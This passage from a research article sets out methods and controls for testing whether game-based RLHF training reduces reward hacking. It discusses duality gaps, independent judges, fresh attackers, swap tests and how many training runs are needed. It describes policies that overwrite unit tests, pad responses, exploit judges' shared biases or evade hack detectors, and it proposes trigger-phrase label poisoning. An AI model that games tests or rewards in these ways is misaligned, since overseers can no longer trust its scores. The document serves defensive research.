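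The choice of checkpoint also affects the results. If the experimenter stops every run at its peak gold reward, the comparison excludes most of the damage from hacking.

### Worst-case value and the duality gap

For pessimistic training, the natural measure is the policy's worst-case win rate over the ambiguity set, without the KL terms. A policy trained to maximise this value should score well on it, so the score mainly shows whether the optimisation worked. A high score is weak evidence against hacking if every preference model in the set overrates padding. A better test uses an ambiguity set that was not used in training, such as preference models fitted to new groups of raters. Values for sets of different sizes are not comparable, because adding models can lower the minimum but never raise it.

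The duality gap has a similar problem in Nash training, because it can be zero under the learned preference model even when a policy only writes hacks, as in the earlier example with three responses. In the coding test bed, if any response that passes beats any that fails, and two passing responses tie, then overwriting the test is as good as solving the problem, so a policy that always overwrites the test also has a gap of zero.

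The useful quantity is the true gap, which uses the true preferences instead of the learned ones. If people prefer a good answer to the hack 90% of the time, a policy that always writes the hack has a true gap of at least 0.4. But a true gap can also come from incompetence. A policy that always writes a plain answer has a true gap of 0.3 if people prefer a better one 80% of the time, even though it exploits nothing. A large true gap is better evidence of hacking when the gap under the learned preferences is small.

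Since nobody can search all possible rivals for a language model, an experimenter can instead train a new rival on the gold preferences after the policy is finished, or find the best reply in a large pool of sampled responses. Either method gives only a lower bound on the gap, since a stronger rival might win more often. The experimenter should use the same search effort against every policy.

### Win rates with unseen judges

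A judge that was not used for training or choosing settings can reveal that a policy scores well only with the preference model it was trained on. Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges picks the worse response 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time, and the extra judges make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

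A judge from the same model family as the reward model is especially risky because it may miss the reward model's errors, as Llama 405B did with a Llama-based reward model. Changing a judge's instructions can also alter a ranking, as it did in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

Before using a judge, researchers can test it for a shared bias by adding a suspected exploit, such as repetitive sentences, to good responses and having the judge compare the two versions. A judge that prefers the padded version can't provide evidence that a policy has stopped padding. Reporting the lowest win rate across judges is also more informative than reporting the average, because the judge that gives the lowest rate may be the only one without the bias.

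### Attacks by a fresh adversary

A new attacker tests whether a reward still has errors that training could exploit. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful in the looser sense if the reward model $R_1$ and the gold reward disagree about which of two responses is better:

$$R_1(x,y_1) > R_1(x,y_2) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2).$$

Similar responses can meet this condition by chance, so Bukharin and colleagues also used the stricter criterion described earlier. TextFooler, an existing attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of held-out prompts by the looser criterion and on none by the stricter one. Bukharin and colleagues could apply only the looser criterion when human or language-model judges replaced the gold reward, so the high success rates against the large published reward models are based on that criterion.

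A success rate of zero may only mean that the attacker was weak. StyleAdv, which changes the style of a text, never succeeded against the reward model that Adv-RM broke on every held-out prompt. An attacker used in training is also a poor test, because the defence has already adapted to it. The final evaluation needs an attacker with a new starting model or search method, and enough compute to break an undefended reward model.

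Measuring how easily an attacker can find errors in a reward tests the reward more than the policy. A policy that stopped training early may contain no hacks even if the attacker succeeds easily. When the attacker fails, the reward may still favour mild padding, but too weakly for the strict criterion to count it.

### Measures that are hard to satisfy together

A policy that is not robust can satisfy any one of these measures by accident, but it usually fails another.

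| How a policy can look robust by accident | Measures that may miss it | Measure that should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| It hardly changes during training | Proxy-gold gap, hack rate, steps until quality falls | Gain in gold reward |
| Its hacks evade the detector | Hack rate | Gold reward, or an independent check of unflagged responses |
| It exploits a bias that its judges share | Win rate with judges | Blind comparisons by people who check the content |
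| It reaches the equilibrium of a faulty preference model | Duality gap under learned preferences | Duality gap under true preferences |
| It resists only the attacker used in training | Success rate of that attacker | Success rate of a fresh attacker |

A practical minimum is four measurements on the final checkpoint:

- the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, with the proxy gain beside it
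- the hack rate on a planted flaw, including failed attempts, with the detector's recall measured again after training
- the win rate, under the gold preferences, of a new rival trained against the finished policy
- a blind human comparison with the policy from ordinary training, on a random sample of prompts

To do well on all four measures, a policy has to improve on the task, avoid a planted flaw that it could have found, withstand a new opponent and produce responses that people prefer. An exploit that fools both the gold reward and the human raters could still go undetected, especially if it is unrelated to the planted flaw.

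These measurements also need several training runs. In the coding test bed, most runs with a countermeasure either avoided the hack almost completely or ended with a hack rate of 40% to 60%. If a method fails in one run out of three on average, there is a 67% chance that the failure won't appear in a single run, and a 30% chance that it won't appear in any of three runs.

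## Controls that separate the effect of the game from a better preference model

Switching from ordinary training to a game usually changes other things too. The game may add a pairwise preference model, extra labels or a second network to train, and researchers may have tuned it more carefully than the baseline. If the policy then hacks less, any of these changes could be the reason. The table gives a control for each alternative explanation. An "arm" is a set of training runs that use the same method.

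| Rival explanation | How it could lower the hack rate | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A pairwise model replaced a scalar one | The two kinds may have different biases | Train both on the same data and use each with every objective |
| The preference model is more accurate | The policy finds fewer errors to exploit | One frozen preference model for all arms |
| The method collected fresh labels | New labels correct errors on the policy's own responses | The same number of fresh labels for every arm |
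| The payoff is bounded | Extreme scores lose their influence | Ordinary training on a sigmoid-bounded reward |
| The policy optimised less | It stopped before it learned the hack | Comparison at equal KL and at equal proxy score |
| The method used more compute or judge calls | Updates are less noisy | Equal budgets |
| The developers tuned it better | The best of many settings looks good partly by luck | Equal numbers of settings, then fresh runs |
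| The reinforcement learning algorithm differs | Some algorithms are more stable | The same algorithm in every arm |

### One frozen model and three objectives

Munos and colleagues say their Nash and ordinary runs are hard to compare fairly because the two methods used different learned models. The simplest remedy is to train one model, freeze it and use it in every arm. A Bradley-Terry reward model works well for this because ordinary training can use its scores directly, and a game can use win probabilities computed from the differences between scores.

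This also lets an experimenter change one feature at a time. Gupta and colleagues note that maximising a Bradley-Terry reward is equivalent to playing a fixed opponent with the log-odds of winning as the payoff:

$$\log\frac{P(y\succ y')}{1-P(y\succ y')} = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

The policy can't change the opponent's score, so that term has no effect on what the policy learns. Three arms then form a ladder:

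| Arm | Opponent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Makes no difference | Log-odds of winning |
| Fixed opponent | Reference policy | Probability of winning |
| Game | Current or recent policy | Probability of winning |

Comparing ordinary training with training against a fixed opponent measures the effect of bounding the payoff, and comparing the fixed opponent with the game measures the effect of a moving opponent. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, a fourth arm with a moving opponent and a log-odds payoff would be redundant, because the log-odds are the difference between the two scores and the opponent's score would still not affect which responses the policy is trained to prefer. The opponent matters only because win probability is a nonlinear function of that difference.

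A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences, so the experimenter should also repeat the fixed-opponent and game arms with a general preference model, which both arms can use without conversion.

Pessimistic training works by changing the preference model, so that model can't be frozen. The pessimistic arm should instead start from the same fitted model and data as the other arms. The two-by-two design and the swap test, described below, then show how much of the benefit comes from the changed model.

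### The fixed-opponent arm

Munos and colleagues ran a version of this control. They trained one policy only to beat the starting model, using the same preference model and settings as for their Nash-MD policies. With PaLM 2 Large as the judge, each of the six Nash-MD policies beat that policy in 66% to 84% of comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that training against a moving opponent improves quality, and a better preference model can't explain the difference.

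The fixed-opponent policy's loss to the others is weaker evidence about hacking, because a fixed opponent also becomes too easy to beat. When the policy wins with probability $P$, a small increase in its score raises that probability in proportion to $P(1-P)$. That factor is 0.25 in an even match and 0.056 at a 94% win rate, which is the rate PaLM 2 Large gave the policy against the starting model. If the preference model gave a similar rate, the same improvement raised the reward less than a quarter as much late in training as at the start, while the KL penalty stayed the same. The policy may have lost because it hacked, as Munos and colleagues suspected, or because it had stopped learning.

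A stronger fixed opponent, such as the finished policy from ordinary training, would help separate these explanations. The experimenter should also retune the KL coefficient for this arm, because a coefficient that suits close matches may be too strong for one-sided ones.

### Ordinary training on a bounded reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied bounded rewards without any game. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares the policy's response $y$ with $M$ responses from the reference policy and averages the results:

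$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y_m))}}.$$

Each term in the PAR reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that $y$ beats one reference response, so PAR is the same as the fixed-opponent arm when the preference model is Bradley-Terry. One reference response worked about as well as ten, but applying the sigmoid to the raw score without a reference response did much worse.

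Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples. The reward model, built from the same base model, matched about 70% of test preferences. DeepSeek-V3 compared the policies' answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates after one epoch (one pass through the data) and at the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

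| Reward used in PPO | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped around a running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| One model averaged from five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaled using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Plain PPO collapsed. When asked to outline a presentation on chips in aerospace, the policy wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics". PAR prevented the collapse. It also kept its win rate over a second epoch, whereas the rescaled reward and the averaged reward model did not. If a game beats plain PPO in a setting like this, its whole advantage may therefore come from having a bounded payoff.

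At their best checkpoints, however, all the methods scored about the same. PAR's final policy scored slightly higher than its supposedly best checkpoint, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. The benefit of bounding the reward was more time in which to stop training, as it was with Adv-RM's hardened reward models. Fu and colleagues say this too, but in their abstract they also claim a lead of at least 5 points on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows a lead of only 3.8 points over the rescaled reward.

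PAR may also work by limiting optimisation. Reward hacking began under several of the other methods once the proxy reward passed about 6, a level PAR never reached in the first epoch. At equal proxy scores up to that level, PAR and plain PPO might differ little.

A bound on the reward has to stay fixed to be useful, and the clipped reward's bound did not. It was set at one standard deviation either side of a running mean, which rises with the policy's scores, so the upper limit rises too. PAR measures every response against a fixed reference policy, and a bounded control arm for a game should do the same.

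The algorithm mattered at least as much as the reward. Fu and colleagues also used GRPO, which compares each response with others for the same prompt, and saw no reward hacking even with the unchanged reward. They think the likely reason is that GRPO has no critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward and that large rewards can destabilise. Nash-MD-PG has no critic either, so in a comparison with PPO, the missing critic could produce the same apparent benefit as the game.

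Their theory adds less than the experiments. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the return to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, but they trained with $\gamma = 1$, which makes the limit infinite. They also prove that the sigmoid reward has less variance than noisy rewards with the same average, but this proof doesn't compare the sigmoid with other bounded functions.

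All the methods also deducted 0.01 points for every token beyond 300, which reduced the reward for padding from the start. The results are therefore better evidence about severe collapse than about the mild padding in most of the game experiments. Fu and colleagues report no repeated policy runs, so the stability of the ranking is unknown.

### Equal KL and equal proxy score

Comparing only the final policies favours whichever method learned more slowly, because less optimisation can itself reduce reward hacking. To rule out this explanation, the experimenter should compare checkpoints from the whole of training, both at equal KL divergence and at an equal score on the frozen proxy.

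For example, with invented figures, ordinary training might end with an 85% proxy win rate over the reference policy and a 40% hack rate, while the game ends at 80% and 34%. If an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary run also had an 80% proxy win rate and a 34% hack rate, stopping early would have worked as well as the game. If that checkpoint had a 39% hack rate instead, the game reached the same proxy win rate with fewer hacks.

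Comparing algorithms at equal KL can mislead. An algorithm that needs more KL for the same gain in proxy score would look safer at any given KL only because it had raised the score less. If training with the game produces less reward hacking at equal KL but not at equal proxy score, this is the likely explanation.

Matching the arms at equal proxy score has a different weakness, because it only allows comparison up to the highest score that both arms reach. If the game never scores as high as ordinary training, the experimenter can't tell how it would have behaved at those higher scores. Running the game with a weaker KL penalty can reduce this problem. The experimenter should also match checkpoints without looking at the gold reward or the hack rate, since seeing them could lead to choosing a pair that favors the desired result.

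### Equal labels, compute and tuning

Some methods collect new preferences on the current policy's responses. When testing these methods, the control policy, trained without the game, should receive the same number of new labels on its own responses, and its reward model should be refitted on the same schedule. Labels on the game policy's responses would be a poor substitute because the two policies may have learned different hacks. For Adv-RM, a fair baseline is a reward model refitted on the same number of labelled pairs from an ordinary policy.

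Pairwise methods can also use far more judge calls. Scoring $n$ responses takes $n$ calls, but comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$. With five responses per prompt, that is 10 calls instead of 5, and with 64 responses it is 2,016 instead of 64. Some methods also need a second training run for a follower or an adversary.

Matching compute by giving the ordinary arm extra training steps would be unfair, because longer training could itself produce more hacking. The ordinary arm should be able to use the compute for more responses per prompt or a wider search over settings. If the comparison is meant to show which method a developer should choose on a given budget, the ordinary arm should also be able to use the compute for a larger reward model.

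Tuning one method more than another can make it look better even when the two are identical. Suppose that every setting has the same true hack rate, and that measured rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 5 settings will look about 5.8 points better than average, and the best of 20 about 9.3 points better, so the method with more settings seems to win by 3.5 points. Trying the same number of settings for each method removes most of this bias, and rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds removes the rest.

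### Why equal accuracy is not equal quality

If the arms use different preference models, equal accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show that the models are equally good at recognizing hacks. Two models could each agree with raters on 75% of ordinary test pairs, but on pairs that set a hack against a good response, one could get 90% right and the other 10%. If one test pair in a hundred is of this kind, the models' overall accuracies differ by only 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1 point for a test set of 2,000 pairs.

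If a policy later writes the hack in 40% of its responses, 48% of random pairs of its responses will contain exactly one hack. The two models' accuracies differ by 38 points on these pairs.

Tamber and colleagues found a milder version of this. Their ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.3% accuracy across two preference benchmarks, and one with combined adversarial training averaged 62.9%. But an automated search using simple character and word edits needed an average of 98 steps against the ordinary model and 276 against the adversarially trained one, counting failed searches as 512 steps.

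A better test measures accuracy on the responses that the finished policies write:

1. Draw random pairs from each finished policy's responses, along with pairs that set one policy's response against another's.
2. Have people, or a gold reward, label these pairs without knowing which policy wrote which response.
3. Test *every* preference model on *every* policy's pairs.

The third step matters because training drives a policy towards the errors of its own preference model. A preference model will usually look less accurate on the policy trained against it than on other policies. Testing each model only on its own policy would not show whether a low score came from a worse model or from stronger optimization against it.

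The pairs should be a random sample, because easy pairs would overstate a model's accuracy. The experimenter should also check whether the predicted probabilities are right. Fu and colleagues compared the trained model's win rate over the starting model, as predicted by the reward model, with the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3. For the methods that reshape the reward, the two rates agreed at first, but the judged rate fell once the predicted rate passed about 80%. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses would not have revealed this drop.

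### Are pairwise judges easier to distract?

Replacing a scalar model with a pairwise one could make hacking worse if comparisons draw attention to irrelevant differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) with four open-weight language models, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 to 72 billion. They prompted each model either to choose between two responses or to score each response from 1 to 7.

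One experiment used pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn dialogues. For each judge, another language model rewrote the response that the judge liked less to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of the preferences implied by the scores. The pattern was similar for all three kinds of rewriting and at both model sizes.

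Their other experiment used responses that all followed a set of formatting instructions, which simple programs could check. The judges had to assess only how well the responses followed those instructions, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The judges gave tied scores 85% to 93% of the time when they scored responses separately, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when they compared responses directly.

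Some of the pairwise reversals may be noise rather than a response to style. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave paired responses average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. Yet both models picked winners in direct comparisons, and their verdicts often changed when the same comparison was repeated. Testing the judge on a rewrite that adds no distracting feature would show how many verdicts change without one.

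Scores could also look more robust than they are. A judge that gave every response 5 out of 7 would never reverse a preference, but it would also never detect a real difference. A fair comparison has to measure both how well each kind of judge detects real differences and how often irrelevant ones change its verdict. *SCAN* (2025) cites earlier studies as finding that pairwise evaluation is usually more reliable overall. Both findings can be true if direct comparison makes a judge more sensitive to small differences of every kind.

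These results don't transfer directly to training. The judges here followed written instructions, whereas a preference model learns from labelled pairs. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores responses one at a time, but it too learns from pairwise choices and so can pick up any bias toward irrelevant features in them. It also produces almost no exact ties. The experimenter should therefore fit a scalar and a pairwise model to the same data, starting from the same language model, and add the same irrelevant features to the responses that each one judges. If these features affect the pairwise model more, a game that uses it is at a disadvantage, and a simple comparison with ordinary training would understate the benefit of the game.

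### Making the preference model worse in steps

In a dose-response test, researchers degrade the preference model by known amounts and train every arm at each level. All arms use the same preference model at each level, so differences in its quality can't explain differences between arms. The test also shows whether the game helps only when the preference model is already good.

Randomly flipping labels is a poor way to do this. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, a model with plenty of data learns

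$$P_\varepsilon - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a 90% preference becomes 74% and a 60% preference becomes 56%. Every preference moves towards a tie without changing direction. For Nash training, this has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by $1-2\varepsilon$, which here makes the penalty two-thirds stronger. More noise could then reduce hacking simply because the policy stays closer to the reference.

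Systematic errors make a better dose. The experimenter can choose a trigger phrase and, in a share $d$ of the pairs where only one response has it, change the label so that this response wins. If a response with the trigger truly beats a good response 20% of the time, the model learns

$$P_d = 0.2 + 0.8d.$$

This gives 36% at $d = 0.2$ and 52% at $d = 0.4$, and the trigger response is preferred more than half the time once $d$ exceeds 0.375. An experiment could refute the theoretical prediction for this case. As in the earlier three-response examples, Nash training may avoid the hack below that threshold, but should give no protection above it if the hack also beats every other response.

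A steady advantage for the game at several levels below the threshold would be good evidence that the objective matters. An advantage at only one level could easily be due to chance or to settings that happened to suit that level. If the game still helps well above the threshold, something other than reaching the equilibrium, such as slower learning, must be responsible.

Tang and colleagues' comparison of two preference models in effect tests two strengths of the pull towards the reference policy, but it does not test the effect of the game.

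### Crossing the model with the objective

When a method changes both the objective and the preference model, a two-by-two design can estimate the contribution of each. The hack rates in this table are invented.

| | Ordinary preference model | Adversarially refitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy objective | 40% | 18% |
| Game objective | 34% | 15% |

Averaged over the two objectives, the hack rate is 37% with the ordinary preference model and 16.5% with the refitted one, so refitting lowers it by 20.5 points. Averaged over the two preference models, the rate is 29% without the game and 24.5% with it, so the game lowers it by 4.5 points. The game lowers the rate by 6 points with the ordinary model and by 3 points with the refitted one, so the interaction is 3 points.

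Researchers who ran only the top-left and bottom-right cells would see a drop from 40% to 15% and might attribute all 25 points to game training, even though the better preference model accounts for more than four-fifths of the drop.

The interaction depends on whether the scale is absolute or relative. On the relative scale, the game removes almost the same share of hacks with the ordinary model (15%) as with the refitted one (17%), so the 3 points alone don't show that a better model makes the game less useful. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results.

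The refitted model must be identical in both rows, so the experimenter should refit it once and freeze it. Its training examples should come from an attacker outside both arms, or in equal numbers from each arm. If they all came from the game policy, the model might resist that policy's exploits well but not those found in ordinary training.

Refitting the reward model can also change the scale of its scores. Halving every score has the same effect on ordinary training as doubling the KL coefficient, so a refitted model with smaller scores would reduce hacking just by making the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. Tamber and colleagues avoided this by normalizing each reward model's scores, using the mean and standard deviation of its scores on the initial model's responses.

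The earlier two-by-two comparison of Gupta and colleagues' experiments can't separate the effect of the game from that of a better preference model, because it varied only the kind of learned model and the use of pessimism and didn't include a refitted, frozen model.

### Training a fresh policy on the final model

The swap test freezes the preference model at the end of adversarial or pessimistic training, then trains a fresh copy of the reference policy on it in the ordinary way. If this policy hacks as rarely as the policy trained in the game, the improved preference model is enough to produce the reduction in hacking, and a developer doesn't need the game policy.

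In the invented example, the fresh policy is in the top-right cell. Its hack rate is 18%, so it achieves 22 of the 25 points of improvement without a game objective. The fresh policy must start from the reference policy, because a copy of the game-trained policy might avoid hacks due to its earlier training and make the frozen preference model look better than it is. The fresh policy also needs enough training to reach the same proxy score as the game policy.

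The experiments with Adv-RM, the Auditor, and Tamber and colleagues' hardened reward models come close to the swap test, because each trained its final policy in the ordinary way on a fixed reward. But Tamber and colleagues had no game-trained policy for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether a game would have added anything.

The swap test is harder to interpret for pessimistic training. In P3O, the preference player keeps adjusting to the current policy. Its final state is fitted to the final policy and may no longer penalise exploits that the policy gave up earlier. A new policy trained against that final state might rediscover them. This would show that the protection depends on continual adjustment, which counts in favour of the game, but it wouldn't show that a rival policy was necessary. The next experiment would train an ordinary policy against a preference player that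 keeps adjusting.

### How many training runs are enough

Every comparison of methods depends on how much results vary between training runs. Thousands of responses from a single run all come from the same policy and share whatever that run happened to learn, so the unit of analysis is the training run rather than the prompt.

Suppose one run of ordinary training has a hack rate of 40% and one run of the game has 34%, each measured on 1,000 prompts. If the analyst treats prompts as the units, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points and the difference looks highly significant ($p \approx 0.005$). But if true hack rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is about 7.4 points and the difference is not significant ($p \approx 0.4$). With this much variation, the prompt-level test would find a significant difference between two identical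 methods with hack rates around 40% more than half the time. Using 10,000 prompts would barely help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the runs.

The usual formula for the number of runs per arm is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2\times(1.96+0.84)^2\times 5^2}{6^2} \approx 11,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The two $z$ values correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A small-sample correction raises the figure to 12. With three runs per arm, the same formula gives a detectable difference of over 11 points, and the corrected figure would be larger still.

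The two-by-two design is efficient for estimating the main effects because every run contributes to both. Ten runs per cell, or 40 in all, would be enough to detect the 4.5-point effect of the objective, but detecting the 3-point interaction would take about 88 runs per cell. That is more than most researchers could run, so they should usually report an interaction as an estimate with a wide interval and not base an argument on it.

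Refitting adds another source of variation. If all the runs in a column use the same refitted model, the results apply only to that model, which may be unusually good or bad. To support a claim about the refitting method, the experimenter has to refit several models independently and train policies on each.

A standard deviation of 5 points may also be optimistic, because runs in the coding test bed split sharply between success and failure. If a third of runs end at 50% and the rest at zero, the standard deviation is about 24 points, and detecting a 6-point difference takes over 240 runs per arm. Researchers should run a small pilot to estimate the variation, and plot every run instead of only the average.

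### Results that would count for and against the game

The experimenter should write down the interpretation of each result in advance, including the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

| Comparison | Would count for the game | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Game and fixed opponent, same frozen model | Fewer hacks, with at least as large a gain in gold reward | Equally many hacks, or fewer only because the policy improved less |
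| Equal KL and equal proxy score | The advantage remains in both comparisons | The advantage disappears at equal proxy score |
| Worsening the model in steps | The advantage appears at several levels of systematic error | No advantage at any level, or one that changes sign unpredictably |
| Two-by-two design | Fewer hacks in both columns | Only refitting the model reduces hacks |
| Swap test | The fresh policy hacks clearly more | The fresh policy hacks about as rarely |

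The comparison with a fixed opponent is the most informative control for Nash training, since the two arms can share everything except the opponent. For pessimistic training, the swap test is more informative. Beating unbounded PPO should count as very weak evidence that the game helps in either case, because PAR also beat it without a game.

Results can also be mixed. A game might reduce a planted hack but increase natural padding, or it might do better with a general preference model but not with a Bradley-Terry one. The second pattern would suggest that preference cycles matter, which the experimenter could check by counting how often the general model's preferences among sampled responses form a cycle.

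Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. With 11 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between arms extends about 4.2 points either side of the estimate. An estimated benefit of 1 point would rule out a true benefit of 6 points, which might be enough to reject an expensive method, but an estimate of 3 points would be compatible with either no benefit or a benefit of 7 points, and only more runs could distinguish between these possibilities.
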